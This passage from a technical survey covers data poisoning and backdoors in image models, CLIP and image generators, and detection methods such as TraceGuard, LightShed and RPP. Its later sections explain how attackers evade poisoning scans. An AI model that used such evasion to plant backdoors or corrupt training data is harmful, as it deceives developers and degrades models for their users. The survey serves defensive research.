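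In the gradient-matching results, though, the defence may not account for all of the drop in attack success. Deep k-NN deleted only 225 images in total, but the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Losing 0.5% of the data is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the researchers may have trained the defended models differently from the undefended ones. A change in training can weaken the attack without any defence. In the EPIC paper, training for 40 passes instead of 200 lowered the success of gradient matching from 45% to 25%.

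SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 bullseye poisons and deleted 61 clean images. The attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from six of 20 trials to two. EPIC found 87 poisons, deleted almost 40,000 clean images and left the success rate at 30%.

SAGE also only partly stopped clean-label backdoors. With a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class poisoned, Narcissus still succeeded 13% of the time and three versions of Wicked Oddities succeeded 27% to 46% of the time, all down from about 90% or more. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and Confusion Training did slightly better than SAGE against Narcissus, but with somewhat lower accuracy. None of these other defences reduced the success rate of any version of Wicked Oddities below 56%.

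FLARE reduced the success rates of all four backdoors to between 5% and 10%, but left models only 46% to 55% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 93% to 95% after SAGE. EPIC did much less damage, leaving models about 88% accurate even after deleting 40% of CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues don't report how many images FLARE deleted. One would expect accuracy near 50% if FLARE had split the dataset into two groups by class and removed about half the classes.

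### Where verified poisons would come from

The researchers gave SAGE two poisons they had made themselves, but a real developer would have to find two in the training data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert who recognised every poison would need to check about 200 images to find two. An annotator who catches 14% of poisons would need to check about 1,400, and would also flag more than 100 clean images.

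Han and colleagues suggest forensic work and incident response as other sources. If a deployed model makes a suspicious mistake, the developer knows the likely target and could search the training set for images whose features or gradients match it. The developer could also compare downloaded files with older copies of the same web images, since a faint change with no ordinary explanation would be strong evidence of poisoning. Both methods suit a developer who already suspects an attack and wants to clean the data before retraining. But they reveal poisons from only one attack, which may not resemble those from another.

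The clean references are a problem too, because SAGE needs all of them to be clean and the researchers didn't test what happens otherwise. When 500 of a class's 5,000 images are poisoned, two images drawn at random from that class include at least one poison 19% of the time. If an image is equally similar to all the poisons in the reference set and much less similar to everything else, then under the formula, one poison marked as clean would lower the image's vote from nearly 1 to about 0.67. Two would lower it to about 0.5, where SAGE may start to miss poisons. Selecting the clean references with Meta-Sift instead of by eye could reduce this risk.

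## Scanning web-scale image–text data and the training sets of image generators

Most scans of labelled images compare an image with others in its class or look for a class that stands out, but captioned images have no classes. One photograph of a dog might be captioned with its breed, another with a line from a pet-food advertisement and a third with a file number, and no label groups them together.

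The datasets are also far larger, and the poisoned share can be far smaller. If an attacker used expired domains to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a scan with a 1% false positive rate would flag about four million clean pairs, or about a hundred for every poisoned pair.

### How CLIP learns, and what a poison teaches it

CLIP, the main type of model trained on such data, has two networks, one that turns an image into a feature vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the original on about 400 million image–text pairs from the web, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as weak and noisy supervision.

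Training compares every image in a batch with every caption in that batch. If sⱼₖ is the similarity between image j and caption k, the loss for image j is −log(exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ)), where τ is a number the model learns. This loss falls as the image becomes more similar to its own caption relative to the others. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images.

To classify a picture with CLIP, a developer compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a banana" and picks the most similar. A backdoor in CLIP therefore links a trigger to a caption. Huang and colleagues added a small black-and-white patch to images from CC3M and gave them captions about bananas. They could download only 2.3 million of the dataset's image–text pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant about 230 poisoned pairs, which were enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

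### Finding poisons by their sparse neighbourhoods

All the patched images share a strong signal that clean images lack, so CLIP puts them in a region of their own, away from the rest of the data. Huang and colleagues look for images in such regions:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect data as usual.
2. Draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and compute the features of all images and captions in each.
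3. For each image q, find its 16 nearest neighbours among the other images and captions in the batch. Record d(q), the distance to the 16th.
4. Score the image by the average of d(q)/d(o) over its neighbours o, where d(o) is the same distance measured from the neighbour.
5. Delete the highest-scoring pairs and train again from scratch.

Suppose five clean images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a poison lies at 10, and the scan uses two neighbours instead of 16. The poison's neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its d is 7. Those neighbours have d values of 2 and 1, so the poison's score is (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25. The clean image at 2 scores 1. Clean images of rare subjects may be far from everything else, but their neighbours are too, so dividing by the neighbours' distances keeps their scores low.

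Small batches help because they separate the poisons from one another. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains a poison only about one time in five, and rarely contains two. When it contains only one, that poison's neighbours are all clean and distant. But this can't be the whole explanation. At a rate of 5%, a batch contains about 100 poisons, more than enough for all of a poison's nearest neighbours to be other poisons, and the scan still had a ROC-AUC of 0.999. At 10%, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.63, but using 256 neighbours restored it to nearly 1.

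### How well the neighbourhood scan works

The result depends on which network computes the image features. The ROC-AUC was at least 0.97 for all ten attacks with ResNet-50, an older design, but ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 with ViT-B/16, a transformer. This table gives the share of clean pairs that the scan wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisons.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
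|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.91% |
| Blend | 0.03% | 62.72% |
| Warp | 0.30% | 22.06% |
| Patch, only on images already captioned "banana" | 11.23% | 79.08% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 4.36% | 56.07% |
| Triggerless, one chosen image | 0.06% | 5.72% |

The patch needed a poisoning rate of 0.1% with ViT-B/16, ten times the rate used with ResNet-50, so that row isn't a strict comparison. A developer who wants to deploy a transformer can still scan the data with ResNet-50, remove the flagged examples, and train the transformer on the rest.

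Even a false positive rate of 0.25% leads to low precision. In the patch test, the scan would flag about 220 poisons and 5,700 clean pairs, a precision of about 4%. When the poisoned images already had banana captions, it would flag about 258,000 clean pairs.

Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of CC3M, using a variant of the score that adjusts for the local shape of the data, and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. The attack that used a photo filter as a trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and the attack with several targets worked 15% of the time. Some of the deleted images were worthless for training anyway, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" that still had the original caption. But a model with 17% accuracy is weak, and a stronger model might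 lose more from the deletion of rare images.

The scan took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards. It compares each image only with its batch, so the time should grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. At the same speed, LAION-400M would take about two days and the 5.85 billion pairs of LAION-5B almost four weeks. Training the first CLIP model takes much more computing time, about 100 GPU-hours for CC3M, and the developer then has to train a second one on the cleaned data.

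Older detectors did worse, and many can't run without class labels. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags images with unusually low loss early in training, had a ROC-AUC between 0.28 and 0.64 with ResNet-50. The loss of a CLIP pair is a noisy signal because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output, took 11.2 hours and reached 0.97 on the patch but 0.49 when the captions were unchanged.

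### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also ran the scan on CC3M without adding poisons. The highest-scoring images included many similar pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." The dataset contains 798 of them, about 0.03% of the pairs, more than the patch attack needed.

To test whether models had learned a shortcut from these pictures, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any image with the cake caption. They found one that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own model, and a similar one that worked on 99% with a public model from the OpenCLIP project. The same search for "a photo of great white shark" found patterns that worked on only 45% and 13%, respectively. The cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches from random pixels, which may explain some of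 the difference. Even so, repeated stock images can evidently act much like poisons, so a developer has reason to remove them whether or not anyone meant harm.

### TraceGuard: looking for what poisons must have in common

The neighbourhood scan relies on one signal, which an attacker may be able to hide. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the point that, to succeed, a small set of poisons must push the model in the same direction often enough to outweigh the clean data.

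The joint effect of poisons that share a pattern z, such as a trigger or a false association, is approximately I(z) = −p⟨∇J, ḡ⟩. Here p is the share of poisons that carry the pattern, J measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and ḡ is the average of those poisons' training gradients. If the gradients point in different directions, they cancel and ḡ is small, so an attacker can't make the poisons entirely unlike one another without weakening the attack.

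A defender can't compute I(z) without knowing which pairs are poisoned. TraceGuard looks for its likely side effects, using an existing CLIP model that never trains on the suspect data. It measures six features of each pair:

- how similar the caption is to the captions of the ten most similar images
- how similar the image is to the images of the ten most similar captions
- whether moving from image neighbours to caption neighbours leads to the same pairs as moving in the opposite order
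- how much closer the pair is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other
- how common its most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset
- how much better the caption fits those of similar images once a phrase is deleted

A street photograph might have a false caption about a banana. Similar photographs have captions about streets, so the first feature is low, and deleting "banana" makes the caption fit the photograph better. If hundreds of unrelated pictures have the same false phrase, its frequency is high.

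TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings of the dataset and counts how many of them place each image–text pair in the top tenth. It then picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and chooses what share p of that ranking to put above a cutoff. For each candidate p, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count above the cutoff minus the average below, and it selects the p with the largest p(c − 2).

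Suppose the average count is 5 in the top 2% of the ranking, 4 in the top 5% and 3 in the top 10%. The contrasts are 4.6, 3.7 and 2.8, and the values of p(c − 2) are 0.052, 0.084 and 0.078, so TraceGuard cuts at 5%. It then tries to improve the selection, for example by replacing it with every pair that contains an uncommon phrase found in much of the selection. In one test, this last stage raised the share of poisons found from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

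Attackers will find it harder to hide agreement between rankings than a single signal, because a change that hides one signal often leaves another. For example, rewording the captions removes a repeated phrase, but the images may still not match their captions. Keeping the rankings separate also makes the method more effective. When Li and colleagues averaged the six features into one ranking and deleted the same number of pairs, five attacks still had success rates between 24% and 100%. With the full method, none of the five succeeded more than 3.2% of the time.

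### TraceGuard's results

The tests covered 19 attacks on CLIP models, on models that generate text about images, and on image encoders. MP-Nav, one of the attacks, uses plausible image–caption pairs to teach a model to confuse two concepts. CLIPScore filtering deletes pairs whose image and caption are dissimilar, and VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether they agree. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent.

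| Filter | Patch | MP-Nav | Average of 19 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 97.40 / 4.55 | 0.00 / 5.09 | 36.54 / 4.55 |
| VDC | 98.40 / 31.01 | 0.00 / 23.41 | 46.90 / 23.04 |
| Huang and colleagues | 4.80 / 4.95 | 10.00 / 2.68 | 7.41 / 3.76 |
| TraceGuard | 100.00 / 4.53 | 100.00 / 4.45 | 98.44 / 5.38 |

After filtering with TraceGuard, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

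In Li and colleagues' test, the neighbourhood scan did no better than random deletion against the patch, although Huang and colleagues had found the patch almost perfectly detectable. Li and colleagues used only 100,000 pairs from CC3M, while Huang and colleagues used 2.3 million, and a CLIP model trained on so few pairs may not learn features that are organised well enough for the scan to work. Neither test establishes how well the scan would work on a billion pairs. Because the two results differ so much, it is worth planting some known poisons in one's own data and checking that the scan finds them.

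The few poisons that a detector misses can be enough to sustain an attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works through captions alone. TraceGuard found 91% of its poisons, yet the attack success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, deleting all the poisons reduced the rate to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how TraceGuard worked. BadCLIP++ is a backdoor designed to be hard to notice, and Text-Guided Backdoor uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger.

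| Attack | Poisons found | Success without filtering | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, images and wording adapted | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, wording adapted | 13% | 33.9% | 16.5% |

The BadCLIP++ result fits the theory, since hiding the poisons ruined the attack. The other attack is a counterexample, because varying the wording hid most of its poisons without clearly weakening it. However, its success varied widely between training runs.

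TraceGuard also deletes some data from every dataset, even a clean one, and this weakness matters more at web scale. It removed 5% to 10% of each clean single-source dataset and 20% of a clean mixture, including 41% of the mixture's CC3M pairs. Removing 5% of LAION-5B would delete more than 290 million pairs.

Its results also depend on details that a developer can't check in advance. It detected every BadCLIP++ poison when it used features from one CLIP model, but 1% when it used features from another. In the main comparison, it detected all the BadCLIP++ poisons in a dataset that was about 0.3% poisoned. But when Li and colleagues built new datasets with different shares of these poisons, it detected none at any of the four rates they tested below 5%. Scanning the largest dataset they timed, which had about 590,000 pairs, took between three and four hours.

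The neighbourhood scan with ResNet-50 is more practical for web-scale sets because it has been tested at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and on up to 12 million image–text pairs. TraceGuard suits smaller fine-tuning sets, where attacks often use plausible pairs and a developer can inspect what it flags.

### Nightshade: changing what a word means to an image generator

Text-to-image generators learn from the same kind of captioned data. An attacker can harm one without a trigger, because users already type ordinary words such as "dog". If enough training images link that word to something else, the generator draws that instead.

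An attacker needs fewer poisoned images than the size of the datasets suggests. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million image–text pairs. More than 92% of the nouns appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Poisoned images aimed at one of these words have to outweigh only the clean images of that subject and closely related ones.

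A crude way to make an image generator connect the word "dog" with cats is to train it on pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This took 500 to 1,000 pairs and is easy to spot. Nightshade, which is related to feature collision, uses a real photograph of a dog with its correct caption, but alters the photograph so that the features a model computes from it resemble those of a cat. The generator learns the same false connection, while a viewer still sees a dog.

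About 100 such images were enough to make most pictures of the chosen subject wrong. But in most tests the researchers were updating an existing generator with only 100,000 new images, so 100 poisoned images made up 0.1% of the new data. They found that attacking a generator trained from scratch on a million image–text pairs took poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the subject. If that ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, spoiling "dragon" would take about 12,000 images, which one artist could hardly supply but a large group might.

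The damage also spreads to related words. With 200 poisoned samples aimed at one concept, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the most closely related concepts and 5% of the time on distant ones. A user therefore can't avoid the problem by typing "puppy" instead of "dog". When the researchers attacked 250 concepts with 100 poisoned samples each, image quality fell even for untargeted subjects.

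### Why artists use Nightshade and Glaze

Glaze, an earlier tool, protects an individual artist's style. It shifts the features of a painting towards a different style, so that a generator fine-tuned on that artist's work produces poor imitations. This works when most of the 10 or 20 images used for fine-tuning are protected. Nightshade targets the large generators that companies train for general use. According to the LightShed project page, the two tools have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times.

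Artists have few other ways to keep their work out of training sets. They can join opt-out lists or add a notice to their websites asking crawlers to stay away, but Shan and colleagues point out that compliance is voluntary and that outsiders can't reliably check whether a company complies. The researchers present Nightshade as a way to make ignoring such requests expensive.

For a company training a generator, the same images are contamination that reduces quality for all users, including those with no interest in the artist's work. Even a company with permission to use most of its images may collect some protected ones by accident. Its filters also can't distinguish an artist's purpose from a vandal's, because the altered pixels look the same.

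### How detectable protected images are

General-purpose filters do poorly against Nightshade. Shan and colleagues tested several, allowing each to flag 10% of clean images. Filtering by loss and filtering by how well image and caption match each found 47% of the poisons, although the matching filter found 89% of the cruder poisons that simply paired cat images with dog captions. An outlier scan on gradients found less than 32%. Deleting half of 300 poisons still left more than enough for the attack to work. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones didn't help much, because the captioning model also described the poisoned dog images as dogs.

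A detector trained on Nightshade's own output does far better. Because anyone can run these tools, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, could produce as many labelled examples as they needed. Their network learns to ignore what a picture shows and reconstruct only the added pattern. According to Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, LightShed then measures the reconstruction's entropy (how varied its values are) and flags the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold. An unprotected image should give an almost blank reconstruction with low entropy.

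LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. A single network can also recognise images from several protection tools. Detection probably works because the patterns these tools add are regular. Martin and colleagues found that the patterns follow the content of the picture instead of resembling random noise, and that applying one tool after another makes them easier to detect. These results apply to tools that a detector's developers can study. A new tool could add a different kind of pattern, and the developers would then have to collect examples and retrain the detector.

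LightShed can also subtract the pattern and recover a usable picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models also removed the protection added by six schemes. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know "they are still at risk".

If a company deletes every image that LightShed flags, its generator isn't poisoned and the artists' work stays out of the training set, which is what the artists wanted. Shan and colleagues anticipated this and wrote that a detected Nightshade image would act as a "do-not-train" filter. The artists lose only if the company removes the pattern and trains on the picture anyway. A developer who finds protected images can therefore respect both interests by treating the protection as a refusal and dropping the images.

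## Attacks that evade scans for poisons

Every scan for poisons relies on an assumption about how they differ from clean images. The assumption may be, for example, that poisons form a separate group in feature space, or that the model learns them unusually early. An attacker who has read about a scan can look for poisons that violate its assumption but still work.

### Poisons with the features of clean images

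A feature scan can find an image of a frog with a white square, labeled "airplane", because the model represents it differently from real airplanes. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) removed most of that difference. They put patch backdoors into two kinds of network, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, and compared ordinary backdoors with hidden ones, whose poisoned images had nearly the same features as clean images.

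| Scan and measure | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures: poisons left in the dataset | 0.6–2.4% | 46.9–68.5% |
| Spectral signatures: attack success after retraining | 0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
| Activation clustering: attack success after retraining | 0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed poisons about as well as chance. The scan deleted 46.5% of the images in the attacked class, leaving 47% of the poisons with one network and 63% with the other. Deleting the same number of images at random would have left about 53%.

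Tan and Shokri assumed that the attacker both supplied images and trained the network whose features the scan examined. Their result therefore applies to a developer who scans a dataset with a model from an untrusted source. A developer who trains the trial model from scratch prevents the attacker from training it.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues published two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that require control of only the training data. Even when the developer trains the model, these attacks make its internal representations of poisoned images overlap with those of clean ones. Yang and colleagues included Adap-Blend in their comparison of nine detectors. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent.

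| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 90.4 / 21.5 | 9.6 / 1.2 | 3.0 / 3.6 |
| SCAn | missed the class | missed the class | missed the class |
| Beatrix | 40.8 / 3.7 | 13.6 / 3.8 | 7.0 / 5.3 |
| FLARE | 1.0 / 9.9 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| AGPD | 97.0 / 0.2 | 94.2 / 1.1 | 97.7 / 33.4 |
| Confusion Training | 0.0 / 5.6 | 98.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 3.9 |
| SPECTRE (with extra information) | 83.4 / 0.2 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 56.0 / 0.1 |
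| SAM-Beatrix | 64.0 / 5.0 | 78.6 / 5.1 | 29.3 / 5.0 |
| SCR | 98.6 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 0.6 | 98.7 / 0.3 |

FLARE combines evidence from every layer but detected almost none of these poisons. AGPD uses gradients, which still differed between poisoned and clean images, but on Tiny ImageNet it also flagged a third of the clean images.

Adap-Blend makes Confusion Training unreliable but does not always defeat it. The scan found none of the poisons on CIFAR-10 and flagged about 2,750 clean images, but it found most of the poisons on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 result is one of the six failures in which it probably picked the wrong classes. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested it against the same attack on a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and measured a true positive rate of 77.2%.

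SCR's results are strong, but Adap-Blend is three years older than SCR and targets earlier feature scans. The table doesn't show how SCR would do against an attacker who had studied it.

Lin and colleagues also tested Adap-Patch. Spectral signatures found 11.7% of its poisons, compared with 55.6% for an ordinary patch, and activation clustering found 20.7%, compared with 56.1%.

### Triggers that work on only one class

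Many scans also assume that a trigger works on images of every class. TaCT, the attack that Tang and colleagues introduced along with SCAn, is limited to one original class, so its poisons overlap more with clean images. Yang and colleagues measured these rates:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 98.2 / 17.1 | 2.8 / 1.4 | 9.0 / 3.4 |
| SCAn | missed the class | missed the class | missed the class |
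| Beatrix | 46.5 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 4.2 | 35.0 / 5.2 |
| FLARE | 88.1 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| AGPD | 95.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 98.0 / 36.0 |
| Confusion Training | 82.7 / 5.0 | 95.2 / 1.5 | 99.5 / 1.6 |
| SPECTRE (with extra information) | 91.8 / 0.2 | 85.2 / 0.1 | 89.0 / 0.0 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 91.0 / 5.0 | 17.6 / 5.0 | 79.0 / 5.0 |
| SCR | 99.8 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 0.6 |

SCAn's failure is surprising because Tang and colleagues designed it to detect this attack, and it worked well on traffic signs. A shortage of reference images doesn't explain the failure. On CIFAR-100, SCAn had 3,000, equal to 6% of the training set, and 1% was enough in the original tests.

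SCR found nearly every poison but wrongly flagged about 2,900 clean images on CIFAR-10. If they all came from the target class, SCR deleted more than half of that class's 5,000 clean images.

### Backdoors that are hard to learn

Hou and colleagues point out that several kinds of scan rely on the backdoor being easier to learn than the real task. Some flag images whose loss falls early in training. Others flag images where a tiny region determines the prediction, or where the prediction stays the same when the scan alters the image or the model.

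This expectation fails for an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger shifts each image's label to the next class in the list. A model can't give the class after "frog" until it can recognise a frog, so the backdoor is at least as hard to learn as ordinary recognition. It also fails for an untargeted attack, where the attacker only wants the model to be wrong. The poisons have random labels, so no simple rule connects the trigger to an answer.

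Hou and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on patch and warp backdoors and tracked the attack success rate over the first ten passes through the data. The rate quickly approached 100% when the backdoor had a single target class. It stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images when the backdoor was all-to-all or untargeted, and was close to zero when it was untargeted. In those two cases, a scan that collects the images a model learns fastest would therefore collect mostly clean images.

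The nine-detector comparison gives no guidance here, because all twelve of its attacks have a single target class.

### Poisons too few to form a group

Clustering and spectral scans need enough poisons to affect the statistics of a class. An attacker can evade these scans by using fewer poisons, as Narcissus does with 25 images, or by hiding them in a very large class. Real datasets often have classes of very different sizes. Lin and colleagues give the example of medical images, where healthy cases can outnumber cancers by more than a thousand to one.

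One experiment shrank nine of the ten classes in MNIST and relabelled a few images from the small classes as the large one. With the number of poisons fixed, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew, since the model already tended to favour the large class. At the most extreme imbalance, poisoning 0.3% of the data, or 18 digits, gave a success rate above 95%.

Detection also became worse as the classes became more imbalanced. When the large class was twice the size of each small one, activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisons and ASSET found 88.1%. At a ratio of 100 to 1, each found about a third, and at 200 to 1 they found essentially none. On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found 75.1% of patch poisons at 2 to 1 and none at 100 to 1.

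The guarantee for spectral signatures helps explain why. It holds only if the gap between clean and poisoned features is large enough, and the required gap grows as the poisoned share of the class shrinks. The gap must be 7.7 standard deviations when a tenth of the class is poisoned, and about 45 when there are 18 poisons among 6,000 clean images.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no scan can work without assumptions, though better scans might fix some of these failures. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to label other things "cat" when they had a hat on them. The hat acts as a trigger even though every training image is plausible and correctly labeled.

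Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers push the predictions of a model trained on CIFAR-10 towards "deer".

In the hat example, one developer could get pictures of cats in hats from an attacker, and another could get the same pictures from a photographer who likes dressing up cats. A scan that looks only at the dataset must give both developers the same result, so it can't determine whether anyone meant harm.

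This is convincing as a limit on detecting intent, but the paper supports it with examples and has no theorem about how often real attacks look natural. A white square in the same corner of 500 mislabelled pictures, for instance, is not a natural feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) extends the examples by finding natural counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor in models trained on clean data. But these are weaknesses in finished models, and they don't show that the training data contains groups of images that a scan would confuse with poisons.

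Developers can also use information from outside the dataset, such as clean references or a record of where each image came from. They may not need to know whether someone planted a pattern deliberately. If hats make a model answer "cat", adding pictures of other animals in hats would improve the model either way.

Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Suppose k training images have some feature, and let g(k) be the model's average margin in favour of the given label on images with that feature. The feature's strength is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. If the average margin rises from 2.0 to 2.1 when the number of poisons goes from 300 to 301, the trigger's strength at 300 is 0.1.

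To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 models per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the images. The estimated strength of the backdoor separated poisoned from clean images with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97 in seven of eight experiments. In the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned and had changed labels, the ROC-AUC was 0.61. Half the poisons were enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding one more had almost no effect. Training on subsets with 30% of the images raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99.

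The researchers calculated those figures from the true list of poisons to test the assumption. The scan has to find the poisons without that list, and its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. After the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the eighth experiment) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in every experiment. The assumption is reasonable for these attacks, but few developers could afford to train 100,000 models.

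### Whether robust training avoids the problem

Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, using poisoned data to train a model that ignores triggers is about as hard as finding the poisons.

They first show that a backdoor can exist exactly when a type of model's memorization capacity, counted over triggered images, is at least one. Memorization capacity is the number of separate sets of unnatural inputs that the type of model can label in any way while still classifying natural inputs correctly.

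Suppose every natural image has three features but the last two are always zero. A linear classifier needs only the first feature, so an attacker can use either of the others as a trigger. If natural images filled the whole space, there would be no unused features for a trigger, and a linear classifier could not have this kind of backdoor.

When a backdoor is possible, the number of poisoned images it needs doesn't depend on the number of clean images. Adding clean data therefore lowers the poisoning rate but doesn't necessarily stop the attack.

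For robust training, Manoj and Blum count an image as an error if any allowed trigger could change the model's answer:

L(h) = average over (x, y) of max over triggers t of 1[h(t(x)) ≠ y]

Here h is the classifier, t(x) is image x with trigger t, and the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model with low L has to call a frog a frog with or without the white square, so it can't fit a poison that shows a frog with the square and the label "airplane". With enough poisons, no model reaches a low loss, and the developer learns that something is wrong. In their tests on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisons.

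Two theorems connect filtering out poisons with training a robust model. The first applies when poisons make up at most a third of the data. If a developer can remove enough of them to make L low on the remaining data while keeping nearly all the clean images, training on what remains gives a robust model. The second theorem is a partial converse. If a method can train a robust model when a share 2α of the data is poisoned, it can also be used to filter out poisons when the share is α, for α up to one sixth.

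The proofs cover two classes and poisons with changed labels, so they don't apply to a hat on a correctly labelled cat. They also assume that the developer knows the full set of possible triggers. Minimising L can also take too much computation. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that filtering is easy, but they do suggest that developers can't avoid the filtering problem by using robust training instead.

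### What RPP certifies

Lin and colleagues describe RPP as the first detector of poisoned training images with a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee. RPP is short for randomized probability perturbation. It measures how much the trial model's class probabilities p(x) change when random noise is added to image x:

score(x) = (1/J) Σ max over classes |p(x) − p(x + εⱼ)|

The εⱼ are J samples of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and three samples were enough. A low score is suspicious, as in PSBD, which uses dropout instead of noise. RPP evaluates each image separately, so it depends less on class sizes.

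RPP sets its threshold using a small set of clean calibration images. With 100 of them and a target error rate of 5%, it flags any image whose score is no higher than the sixth lowest calibration score. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is 6/101, or 5.9%.

The measured rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on the imbalance. Chance variation in the calibration set should move the rate by only two or three percentage points. A likely cause of the remaining variation is that the trial model had trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images, so the two sets weren't comparable.

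The guarantee for poisons concerns the trigger's size ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. According to the theorem, RPP is certain to detect a poison if

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here p is the probability the model gives the target class on the triggered image, q is an upper limit on the chance of that answer for the noisy image without the trigger, and ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score. RPP estimates ζ with its threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the trigger's size must be at least 1.26.

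However, the proof shows only the converse, that a triggered image with a score of at most ζ must have a trigger at least this large. That rules out detecting smaller triggers but doesn't guarantee detecting larger ones. If a large trigger stops working under noise, the probability of the target class could fall from 0.99 to 0, giving a score of 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.5. Noise does weaken real triggers. On balanced CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 1 lowered a patch attack's success from 100% to 77.4%.

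RPP is therefore better judged by its measured results. It detected 90.4% to 99.9% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 when the patches were of size 0.8 or more. At a class ratio of 100 to 1, it detected every poison from one patch attack and 52% to 80% of those from nine other attacks, outperforming most of the twelve defences it was compared with.

Its main drawback is false alarms. In the running example, even a false-alarm rate of 5.9% would flag about 2,900 clean images alongside at most 500 poisons, a precision of 15% or less. It also needs calibration images that match the training data, and it isn't designed for backdoors with several triggers or target classes.

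### What a fair adaptive test must include

Few papers test adaptive attacks well. Researchers should first state what the attacker knows and controls. They should test a scan for training data against an attacker who knows its scoring rule and default threshold but can change only the data. The defender must then keep those settings fixed.

A test of a scan should also give the attacker several serious attempts. Lin and colleagues tried two strategies against RPP on CIFAR-10. The first used triggers smaller than 0.8 and raised the poisoning rate to 10% to keep the attack working. RPP found 99.7% of these poisons on balanced data but only 46.5% when the class imbalance was 200 to 1. The second made the model less certain about triggered images, and detection fell from 90.0% to 59.7% with the same change in imbalance. Neither strategy optimises the poisons directly against RPP's score, so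 an attacker who did that might evade it more often.

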